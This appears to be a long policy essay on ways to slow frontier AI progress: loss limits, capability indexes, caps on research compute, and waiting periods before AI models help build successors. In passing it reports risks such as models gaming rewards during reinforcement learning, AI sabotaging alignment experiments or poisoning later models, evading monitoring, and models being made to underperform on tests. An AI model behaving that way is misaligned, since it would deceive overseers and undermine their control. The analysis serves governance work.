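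Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve comes from how the company measured it. One possible cause is that OpenAI tested its models on code. Newer models train on more code and may have improved at it more than at other things. Ivanov checked this in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* by measuring the losses of models with public weights on web text, code and a miscellaneous collection. The three losses moved closely together, which weakens the objection but doesn't disprove it for OpenAI's models. OpenAI acknowledges that its code sample is small.

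Another possible cause is that GPT-4o changed how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens. Suppose the negative log probabilities over 100 characters of code add up to 27. If the old model splits the code into 30 tokens, its average loss is 0.90. If a new model uses longer tokens and needs only 25, its average is 1.08, although it predicts the code just as well. Unless OpenAI corrected for this, GPT-4o and its successors may look worse than they should next to GPT-4, and some of the flat stretch before 2026 may not be real. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens removes the problem, giving 0.27 for both models.

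Even if the drop is real, it may not continue. The forum commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming together. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining, applied a backlog of ordinary improvements and used computing power it already had. This explanation implies that the decline will slow once the backlog runs out. It matches the timing well, and METR's two-line fit cannot distinguish it from a lasting acceleration caused by AI-run research.

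### What a limit on loss would miss

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on December 4 and agreed that loss is an excellent research tool, since researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that loss has also remained informative while many tests became too easy. Kaplan's main objection is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, which now produces much of what models can do.

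The figures in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) show how much it leaves out. The last column is Anthropic's version of a capability index, which combines the results of many tests into one score:

| Model | Pretraining loss on OpenAI's code | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o3 to reason at length before answering. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, even though o3 scores 12 points higher. Anthropic saw the same pattern in its models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

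Ivanov estimated how much progress would remain under a fixed limit on loss. He modeled the scores of 19 reasoning models on the public version of the index as a function of the base model's loss and the release date. The models had public weights and were released between January 2025 and July 2026. At a given loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. Regardless of loss, the best open models were gaining 13.3 points a year, so 52% of the improvement would have continued under the limit, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%.

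A loss limit would therefore cut the rate of progress by about half at most, if the result also holds for the closed models at the frontier, which Ivanov is unsure about. The remaining half would probably speed up, because companies that could no longer improve pretraining would put more money and talent into everything else. The estimate for a fixed compute cap is similar, since on Ho and colleagues' figures a cap would leave progress at a little over half its past rate. A loss limit ought to be stricter, because it also blocks better pretraining methods. But the two estimates come from different models and years, so we can't tell from them which rule would slow AI more.

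Kaplan sees this shift as a danger in itself. In reinforcement learning, a model may learn to earn its rewards in ways its developers did not want. A limit on pretraining could push companies towards this riskier way of gaining the same ability. Lorica reports that Anthropic also warns that companies could use the waiting time to find better ways to train models. A company that did so might make a large jump in ability as soon as it had permission to continue.

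Kaplan's remaining objection is that a company can raise or lower its model's loss by changing the training data or the test format. Loss would still be useful to Anthropic as one of several measures. According to oaoage, the company wants to combine measures of a model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research, and it plans to share data with OpenAI and others. The measure of research speedup is closest to what worries Kaplan most, recursive self-improvement without human oversight, but it is also the one that two companies are least likely to calculate in the same way.

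### Capability indexes

An ordinary test is a poor basis for a lasting limit because models eventually score near its maximum. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects, the best score rose from 43.9% in 2020 to 86.4% with GPT-4 and 90.2% with GPT-4.1, according to Understanding AI. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so no model can score much above 93% without having trained on the answer key, and companies have stopped reporting MMLU scores.

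The Epoch Capabilities Index gets around this with the method of Ho and colleagues, which resembles the way examiners compare students who sat different papers. Each model has an ability C, and each test has a difficulty D and a steepness a. The expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

On a test with a difficulty of 140 and a steepness of 0.1, a model with an ability of 130 would score 27%, one at 140 would score 50%, and one at 160 would score 88%. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the scores of many models on many tests. The models don't all have to take the same tests, and researchers can add harder tests to the same scale as old ones become too easy.

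Epoch AI finds that the highest score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. The difference between GPT-4o and o3 equals about 19 months of progress at that rate. A government could use the index to set a fixed limit on scores, or to limit how fast the highest score rises, for example to seven points a year.

A limit based on measured ability is hard to enforce because the scores are imprecise. Epoch AI gives Claude Fable 5 a score of 162.5, with a 90% range from 159.3 to 165.8, which is as wide as five and a half months of frontier progress. A company told to stop at 163 could dispute for months whether its model had reached that score.

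The index also changes with the choice of tests. Anthropic maintains its own version, which is why it scores GPT-4o at 127 and o3 at 149, while Epoch AI scores them at about 129 and 147. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of tests, mostly internal ones, according to a summary titled *Epoch AI*, and its scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, could not get a clear explanation of how the two indexes differ. His best guess is that Anthropic's contains more coding and agent tasks, while mathematics has more influence on the high end of Epoch's. He would watch Anthropic's for signs that AI is speeding up its own development.

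The choice of tests can affect whether progress seems to be accelerating. Epoch AI looked for a speedup in four measures and found none in the one based on WeirdML, a coding test that allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools. The blogger nostalgebraist writes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that a trend in the best score can also hide differences between companies. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, and Anthropic's did in late 2025. Someone tracking only the best score might conclude that the whole industry had sped up twice, when each company had sped up once.

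Progress also accelerated at different times when measured by loss than when measured by the index. Epoch AI found that the best index score began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. OpenAI's loss was hardly changing at the time. When the loss began to drop quickly in 2026, neither Epoch's index nor METR's showed a matching change. In a December 5 note that they describe as less thoroughly reviewed than their reports, METR researchers suggested that models also differ in how well they use long answers. Techkoll explains that progress in this skill can raise test scores while loss stays almost the same. That explains 2024 quite well. It explains 2026 only if progress in using long answers slowed just as pretraining sped up, which is possible but harder to confirm.

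### Private tests, gaming and comparison

Companies normally want high test scores, and may train on published questions to get them. Private tests prevent this, but outsiders can't check them. If a company's limit depended on its own private tests, the company would be judging for itself when it had to stop. The skills relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure, as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports after assessing them with METR's index.

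Under a limit the usual incentive reverses, because a company gains by making its model look weaker than it is. The measures differ in how easy this is and in how early a company can read them:

| Measure | When a company can read it | How it could make a model look weaker | Whether two companies' figures compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before the run | Leave some stages out of the count | Yes, if both count the same stages |
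| Pretraining loss | During pretraining, with a forecast beforehand | Move some training material to a later stage | Only on the same text, counted per character |
| Public capability index | After reinforcement learning | Test with little thinking time, or report only unfavourable tests | Within a few points, on the same tests |
| Private tests | After reinforcement learning | Test with little thinking time | Only if the same outside group runs them |

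Loss gives the earliest warning of the three ability measures. Engineers watch it throughout pretraining and can stop when it reaches the limit. A capability index may show that a model is over the limit only after the company has finished and paid for it. Developers can test unfinished versions, but a base model that has not yet learned to follow instructions or use tools will do badly on many tasks that the finished model can do.

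Loss is also easy to falsify. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its loss on any text containing a Z is infinite, though it may be extremely capable. A less extreme version would also work. If one token in a hundred is a certain symbol, and the model assigns it a probability of one in a million, each occurrence adds 13.8 to the total loss and the average rises by about 0.14. That is nearly the whole difference in loss between GPT-4 and the model that made the breakthroughs in mathematics. An inspector who looked at the losses token by token would notice this trick, but would find it much harder to object if a company moved most of its code data from pretraining to a later stage, because the company might have good technical reasons for doing so.

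Honest companies face a version of the same problem. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared model designs and data collections from 2019 to 2025. They used test scores instead of loss on a fixed text, because that loss can't fairly compare models trained on different data. In their small experiments, better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12 and better model designs by a factor of 3.7. If the same holds for frontier models, the largest source of pretraining progress also makes losses hard to compare.

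A model's test score depends on how much computation it uses for each answer. Epoch AI gives GPT-5.5 a score of 158.7 and GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses more, 161.7. A company near a limit could submit a model for testing at the lower setting and sell it at the higher one, so a rule would have to require testing at the highest setting that anyone will use, including the company's own staff.

*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, for now, OpenAI and Anthropic can compare only the shapes of their loss curves, because each measures loss on its own data and in its own units. An outside body could fix this by running every company's base model on a secret collection of recent text and code. Ivanov did something similar on a small scale, using only material newer than the models' training data and a measure of loss that doesn't depend on how each model divides text. He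 could do this because the models' weights were public. For frontier models, companies would have to give the outside body access to base models that they normally keep private.

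## Capping the share of compute spent on AI research

Companies find better training methods by running experiments, most of which are far too small to reach any threshold for training runs. A research-compute cap covers these experiments because it counts the compute used for small tests, large training runs, and the AI models that do research inside the company. Larsen and Dean have proposed the most detailed version.

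### Why limit the experiments

Suppose a researcher has an idea for filtering training data. To test it, the researcher trains one small model on filtered data and another on unfiltered data, then compares them. Many such ideas fail, so a company has to run a lot of tests to find the few worth using in a large run. As Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out, a company gets little from new ideas if it lacks the compute to test them, and little from extra compute if it has no good ideas to test. Tadepalli represents this with a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, who writes about AI timelines:

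rate of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Under this formula, halving research compute slows software progress by 27%, and a company would need 76% more labour to make up the loss. AI models can supply that labour, but the compute used to run them also counts toward the cap.

Tadepalli uses the formula to reinterpret an estimate by METR that Anthropic's research sped up over the past year and that AI caused 80% of the speedup. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy them more compute. Once Tadepalli accounts for that, AI's share of the speedup falls below half, which makes restricting research compute more promising.

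Delaying only the large runs also creates a problem that Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, calls a "software overhang". Researchers keep finding better methods while they wait, then use them all at once when a run is approved. If methods improve sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, an 18-month wait would store up a fifteenfold gain in efficiency. At half that rate of progress, the gain would be about fourfold. Lifland adds that China could steal the unused methods in the meantime, or they could spread in other ways.

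### From a log of jobs to a published split

Capping research compute requires measuring it. Larsen and Dean want each company to keep a database that records everything its chips do, measured in chip-hours. For a research job, the company would record the owner, chip type, time, code and datasets. For a customer's request, it would record the account, the model, the number of tokens and whether the exchange is later used for training. It would also keep the transcript, unless it has promised the customer not to store one.

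The log also has to record which jobs started which. An employee might ask an AI agent to tidy up some code, which looks like ordinary office work, and the agent might then launch fifty training experiments. Larsen and Dean would therefore have the company link each research job to the agent that started it and to any jobs or agents the job starts.

The next step is to convert the hours of different chips to a common unit, such as the hours an Nvidia H100 would need for the same work. Suppose a company has 100,000 H100s and 100,000 newer chips that are each 2.5 times as fast. If it does all its research on 40,000 of the newer chips, research takes up 20% of its chips but 29% of its computing power. If the conversion rate overvalued old chips, the company could also make its research share look smaller by buying many of them and using them to serve customers. Larsen and Dean want companies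 to publish their conversion rates.

The company then uses AI classifiers and human reviewers to sort the work into capabilities research and everything else. Larsen and Dean count any work that makes models more capable as capabilities research, even if it also makes them safer. This includes experiments on algorithms and data, generating or filtering training data, training more capable models, and any internal use of AI that supports this work. They admit they have no precise definition. The company also estimates how much of its compute sits idle, for example in spare machines or new racks not yet in use.

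Every two weeks or so, the company would publish the resulting split, with an explanation of its method and an estimate of the error. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects it had not classed as capabilities research, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they used. Larsen and Dean would first put these reports in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, then move them somewhere with more serious penalties for false statements, such as a company's financial disclosures. They expect this to make chief executives and boards check their staff's figures much more carefully.

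Finally, an outside auditor checks the report. Lifland divides the job into checking that the chips the auditor can see are doing what the company claims, and checking that the company isn't using any others. The auditor therefore needs both the company's log and an inventory of its compute. Lifland thinks almost every other way of slowing AI needs the same audit, because a company could use unmonitored chips to break the rule.

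### Moving compute from research to customers

Larsen and Dean illustrate the cap with an example company:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer service that feeds back into training | 2% | about 1% |
| Other customer service | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

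The first two rows make up the company's capabilities total, which falls from 66% to 20%. About 70% of the freed compute goes to customers, and the rest is split equally between misuse classifiers and safety or other permitted research. Because the company can earn money from most of the freed compute, the plan is probably easier to win support for than a rule that leaves chips idle.

It is less obvious that customers should get so much of the freed compute. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its compute among capabilities research, safety research and customers. A regulator limits how much service customers lose and how long any new ability can be delayed. In a scenario where full-speed development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, moving compute from customers to safety research early on reduces the chance to 51%.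 The best rule Gan tested that also cuts capabilities research lowers it by at most one more percentage point. This is partly because of the limit on delay, so we can learn little from the model about a long slowdown. But the result does suggest that where the freed compute goes could matter as much as the cut.

### The estimate of a one-year delay

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a period of very fast recursive self-improvement, by a year. This is somewhat stricter than the 20% cap in the example.

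How much time a cap buys depends heavily on how fast companies add compute. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Suppose research compute grows fourfold a year, in line with spending, and a cap cuts it from 66% of the total to 15%, a factor of 4.4. The capped company then has as much research compute as it would otherwise have had

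log 4.4 / log 4 = 1.07 years

earlier, or about 13 months. It stays 13 months behind for as long as the cap and the growth continue. That is close to Larsen and Dean's figure, but it is only a sanity check. It ignores the growing amount of research labour that AI supplies, which the cap restricts only partly, and a dollar buys more compute each year.

The calculation also shows a weakness of capping the share, which is that the amount of research compute can still grow. Under a 15% cap that began in January 2027, the company's research compute would pass its old level around February 2028 and keep growing. Serving more customers might even speed this up by bringing in money to pay for more chips. A separate proposal from June 2026, *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, avoids the problem with a hard limit on total research compute. But an absolute limit becomes stricter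 every year, and a government would face growing pressure to raise it. If the company's total compute quadrupled, a limit originally set at 15% of the total would fall to less than 4%.

Larsen and Dean call a year "most likely insufficient" to prevent AI models from taking control from people, and they want governments to use the time to set up something more durable, such as Plan A or MIRI's international agreement. They published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and they say they aren't very confident in any particular detail.

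### The August version: minimum shares

Three months earlier, AI Futures Project had proposed pursuing the same goal by setting minimums for other uses of compute instead of a maximum for capabilities research. For example, a company could be required to devote at least 70% of its compute to outside customers and 25% to safety research that it publishes, leaving at most 5% for everything else, including capabilities research.

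The group chose publication because it doubted that a regulator could tell safety research from capabilities research. Companies know far more about their own work than a regulator does, and most projects probably mix the two. If a company did capabilities research with its published share, it would pay for all the compute and have to give the results to its competitors. An auditor would mainly have to check that the company had published the work.

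A company may not want to use its best methods in experiments that its rivals can read about, so publication could lead researchers to test safety ideas on systems that differ from the ones customers use. The group would let companies withhold some code, such as code that reveals a model's design, and let safety researchers ask the auditor for further exceptions. It would also start with a safety minimum of about 5%, low enough that little would be lost if companies spent it all on capabilities, and raise it to 25% once the arrangement worked.

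| | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | At least 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research | At most 15% for capabilities research |
| Left for capabilities research | 5% | 15% |
| How it separates safety from capabilities | Publication removes most of the incentive to cheat | The company classifies the work and an auditor checks |
| Training on customer data | Forbidden | Counted as capabilities research |
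| Start date used in the modelling | When AI can fully automate software engineering | January 2027 |

The stated cap in the August version is three times as strict. But the group assumed in its modelling that the safety research would help capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would, so the effective cap is 10%.

The group also has doubts about fixing any share permanently. With a constant share, most of the extra time comes while models are still fairly weak. The group would rather have that time later, when progress is more dangerous and more capable models could help with safety research. It therefore wants the government to measure models' abilities and adjust the minimums as those abilities rise. elifland and romeo would add a waiting period for a similar reason. They think a research cap is about as good as a waiting period or slightly better, but that the two would work best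 together, since the cap slows research immediately and the waiting period has more effect in the long run.

### What companies have disclosed

Anthropic has begun to publish some of the information that such a rule would need. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* included compute allocation as one of three measures, and the company plans to let outside evaluators monitor them. For the week of July 13 to 20, it estimated that safety work used about 6% of its research compute, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). AI-run research used about 12%. A rule covering only AI-run research would therefore have exempted most of Anthropic's research compute that week, although AI's effect on the research may be much larger than its share of the compute.

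Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, most of it for research and development and less than a third for serving customers (Downing 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). Epoch AI estimated from press reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on running models for customers, a split of about 60 to 40. If the figures are comparable, Anthropic's compute has shifted further towards research, the opposite of what either version of the proposal would require.

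Larsen and Dean's example company is similar. It uses 21% of its compute to serve customers and 68% for research. Safety and other permitted work get 4% of the total, or about 6% of the research compute. Anthropic's safety work probably uses about 4% of its total compute, so the 5% starting minimum would be a modest increase and the 25% minimum roughly a sixfold one. Larsen and Dean might put Anthropic's share below 4%, because they would count safety work that also improves capabilities as capabilities research.

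The same cap would affect companies differently. OpenAI split its compute about equally between research and customers in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI chip users explorer*, so it would have less to move from research to customers. But Josh You finds that OpenAI's spending on compute is growing threefold a year, more slowly than Anthropic's, so the smaller cut would take just as long to make up. With those figures, a 15% cap would also put OpenAI's research compute about 13 months behind. Leicht writes that Mark Zuckerberg got people excited about the idea by suggesting that Meta might move compute from research to customers, but that cynics might see this as a small sacrifice for a company better known for distributing products than for breakthroughs.

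### Ways around the cap

Leicht thinks limits on inputs are popular because they are easy to measure and agree on, but says they also "seem fairly easy to game". Larsen and Dean partly agree, arguing that their basic method would not hold up if companies were determined to get around it.

The simplest way around the cap is to relabel research. A company could describe a project to improve its models' reasoning as a study of whether their reasoning is safe, and the description might even be true. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than let useful capabilities research through. Random sampling helps too. Suppose 1 of the 11 points in the example company's permitted research is really capabilities research. A sample of 30 projects would have about a 94% chance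 of including some of it. But someone would still have to recognise it, which is harder when the company writes the project descriptions.

A company could also pay another firm to run experiments or generate training data on chips that don't appear in its own log, or use a competitor's model for its research. Larsen and Dean worry that relabelling and the use of outside compute could both happen without anyone lying outright, so they want each report to state explicitly that the company has done neither. Physical measurements could help with chips whose location the auditor knows. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) was able to detect hidden training from the electric current a chip draws, though a company could defeat the method unnoticed by corrupting the initial recordings.

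Customer data becomes a bigger loophole after the reallocation, because customers then use about half the company's compute. When a model works through a customer's problem, it produces text that the company could train on. If the example company secretly trained on a fifth of this work, about 10% of its compute would be supporting research unreported, on top of the 20% it reported. Larsen and Dean count material that the company paraphrases before training on it, but an auditor would have to trace where the paraphrase came from. The August ban is simpler because the auditor wouldn't have to measure how much customer data went into training. It also forbids buying AI-generated data from outside firms.

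Larsen and Dean argue that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even when companies try hard to cheat. If that means 6% of a company's total compute, a company that reported using 15% for AI research could really be using 21%, which is 40% more than the rule allows. By Greenblatt's formula, software progress would then be about 16% faster than intended. The cap would still have a large effect, since the example company started at 66%. If it means 6% of the reported figure, the error would be less than one percentage point and would hardly matter.

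The public may have to trust an auditor's finding that a company is complying with the cap, without seeing the evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. A detailed account of how a company uses its research chips would be sensitive for the same reason, so rival companies that each agree to slow down only if the others do would probably need an auditor they all trust.

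No audit can stop research compute from becoming more productive. If the compute needed for a given result falls sixfold a year, after ten months a company could fit the experiments that once took 66% of its compute into 15%, even without new chips. The cap slows these efficiency gains, which a cap on training runs does only if it also restricts research. By Greenblatt's formula, the cut from 66% to 15% would nearly halve the rate of software progress, extending the ten months to about nineteen. However, the company could fully offset the cut with 3.4 times as much research labour. Hiring that many people would be hard, but AI researchers that are more capable and use less compute might supply the labour within the cap.

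## Restricting the use of AI models to build better AI models

Under a research-compute cap, a company could still make up for the lost compute by using more capable AI models as researchers. Another kind of research limit restricts which AI models may help build the next ones, or how soon they may start.

### How AI speeds up AI research

Suppose people working alone would need 360 days to develop the next model. If the current model doubles the speed of their research, they need 180 days. If the new model triples the original speed, its successor takes 120 days, provided the work is no harder than before. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) splits this loop into three steps: a more able model supplies more research labour, more labour raises the total research effort, and more effort produces a more able model. The loop weakens if any step weakens. For example, extra labour adds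 little when researchers are short of chips for experiments, and each improvement may be harder to find than the last.

AI can assist this research or direct it. When it assists, a researcher chooses the question, the model writes the code and perhaps runs the experiment, and the researcher interprets the result. When it directs, the model also chooses the questions and decides what to try next. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei describes a similar range. At one end are jobs that models have done at AI companies for years, such as writing code to filter data. At the other is "full RSI", in which models build their successors without human intervention or understanding. Amodei thinks that models can't do this yet but may be able to soon, and that no company should let them.

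So far, AI mostly assists human researchers. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's staff have described early signs of more autonomous work in some parts of model training. Benjamin Todd projected from Anthropic's internal data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, and that nearly full automation was plausible by the end of that year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his forecast approvingly.

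Besides the concern about speed, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* warns that AI systems could sabotage alignment experiments or poison the training of later models. People are more likely to notice this if they still direct the research.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not ask for or receive access to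 try the unreleased models itself, Brinsa reports.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. The public part of the evidence rests on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Analysis | Rate of improvement since October 2025, relative to the earlier rate |
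|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative ways to analyse the tests | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement, including unpublished evidence | About 2 times |

The interval in the first row covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The second row shows the results when METR changes its assumptions, for example about how the difficulty of the tests is distributed. Most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two explanations for the lower figure in the third row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

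Including recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump at the release of Claude Mythos, with no lasting change in the trend. The internal models make that reading harder to defend. However, Anthropic progressed fairly slowly for a period before late 2025, which may make the later speedup look larger than it is.

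METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the speedup. It subjectively estimated that AI accounted for 80% of the speedup, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much AI contributed. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) considers the central finding significant despite these limits, partly because METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This may be the assessment's most important claim for anyone designing a speed limit, but readers can't check it because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic agreed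 with many of the conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check.

The figure of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the automation of research is a plausible cause. Cotra, who did not work on the assessment, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. In its share-sale filing, the company said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. By the end of November it had said that it met the threshold, Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*.

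In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that the speedup was "not yet" a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. The uncertainty runs from 1.3 to 3, so nobody can say on which day the company passed 2.0. A law that took effect at a speedup of two would invite the same dispute.

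### Other measures of automation

The measures Anthropic published in September cover compute allocation, how much of its AI research is done by AI, and how well people oversee AI agents. Other proposed measures include the share of research spending that goes to capital instead of people, how researchers spend their time, and how often AI models subvert the work they are given. The last two could help show whether people still understand and control the research, which a measure of speed can't show.

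Different measures give very different impressions of the same company:

| Measure of AI's effect at Anthropic in 2026 | Figure | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Code shipped per engineer, compared with 2021–2025 | 8 times | Whether the code was useful |
| Employees' estimates of their own speedup, October | 12 times on average | Time spent waiting for other people and experiments |
| Growth of the capability index, compared with the earlier rate | 1.9 times | Progress on open-ended work |
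| AI-run research as a share of research compute, July | 12% | AI's help with research that people run |

The figure of 12 comes from informal Slack polls that employees answered with emoji, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. In an earlier review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company for relying on a staff survey. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's own research had shown that people answer such questions poorly.

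Public tests give only limited evidence of how well AI can do AI research. Anthropic points to CORE-Bench, which gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had essentially solved the test fifteen months later. Reproducing results is useful in a laboratory, but the test doesn't measure whether a model can come up with the experiment. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that existing evidence is insufficient to measure or forecast the automation of AI research. Almost all of that evidence comes from what companies choose to release.

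A waiting period has the advantage of not requiring any of these figures. A regulator needs to know when a company finished a model and what it then used the model for, but not how much faster the research has become.

### Why more code need not mean faster progress

Restricting the use of AI in research would achieve little if AI doesn't speed up progress much. The sceptics' simplest argument is that writing code is only part of research. Suppose it takes up 40% of a researcher's time, and AI makes it eight times as fast. The other 60% takes as long as before, so the whole job takes 0.60 + 0.40/8 = 0.65 of the original time, and the researcher works only about 1.5 times as fast. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, the researcher would work only about 1.7 times as fast. This is an example of Amdahl's law. At Anthropic, for example, human review became the bottleneck as Claude wrote more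 of the code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic thinks its eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Experiments also need chips, so adding research labour alone does not speed up progress proportionally. By Greenblatt's formula, with research compute unchanged, a company needs 3.5 times as much research labour to double its rate of software progress, and 12 times as much to make progress about four times as fast. Researchers could therefore feel much more productive while the company's models improve at only twice the old rate.

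*AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of judgement that good researchers need. One is predicting which results from small experiments will hold up in a large run. AI can practise this because the large run eventually shows whether the prediction was right. The other is knowing whether a better test score means a better model, which is slow and hard to check. In the main scenario, AI improves at the second skill one-sixth as fast as at the first, and models that outperform top human experts across the board arrive in February 2029. If AI improves equally fast at both, they arrive in June 2027.

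The argument about code does not weaken METR's estimate much, since the estimate measures how fast models improve, not how much code engineers write. The argument about judgement is a stronger objection, because the evidence for the estimate comes mostly from tasks with clear answers. Davidson thinks a twofold speedup from more labour already rules out the strongest claims about compute bottlenecks, though bottlenecks could still appear later. Anyone who doubts that AI caused the speedup also needs another explanation, such as progress having become easier. Forecasters had mostly underestimated the speedup. Mowshowitz points out that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

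### Ways to write the rule

The proposals range from forbidding one kind of research altogether to delaying a new model's part in it by two weeks.

| Rule | When the clock starts | Models covered | Permitted uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on AI research without human direction | No clock | All | AI assistance that a person directs |
| Ceiling on ability | No clock | Models above a set score | Anything except AI research |
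| AI Futures Project: about 9 months | When training ends | All models | Anything except AI research, ideally with exceptions for testing, safety research and monitoring |
| annawang: 10 days, possibly rising to 90 | When an auditor receives the model's fingerprint | Model families substantially more capable than the last to complete a wait | Safety testing, further training of the same model, approved emergencies |
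| Amodei's proposed law: 60 to 90 days at first | Not specified, presumably when training ends | Frontier models with significantly greater capabilities | Anything except making future frontier models more capable |
| Anthropic's trial: 14 days | When training ends | Anthropic models that advance the frontier | Anything except research to make future models more capable |

A ban on research without human direction would most directly address Amodei's worry about full RSI, and lawmakers have introduced bills against AI self-improvement. Such a ban is also the hardest to define. An employee who approves five hundred experiments a day, all proposed by an AI model, directs the research only formally. A stricter rule might require a person to understand and answer for each important decision. That would slow AI-assisted research too, because checking the work would take up the time AI had saved.

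AI Futures Project mentions a capability ceiling as a more complicated alternative to its nine-month wait. The government would set a maximum score on an index, and a company could use only models below it for AI research. Under a fixed ceiling, the models used for research could not become more capable, so the delay would grow for as long as the ceiling lasted. The company could still run more copies of the permitted models as its computing power grew. It would also have a reason to make a strong model score low. The group thinks auditors could catch this, for instance by training the model briefly on AI research tasks to see whether its score jumps.

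The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, quoted in Willison (2026), has suggested barring the company with the best model from using it for frontier research, while letting everyone else do so. Howard thinks the frontier would then, by definition, stop advancing, but the second-best company could still advance it by using the leader's model to build a better one. The rule would, however, take away the leader's most valuable private advantage. Howard doesn't want to slow AI down, and offered the idea as a challenge to companies that say they do.

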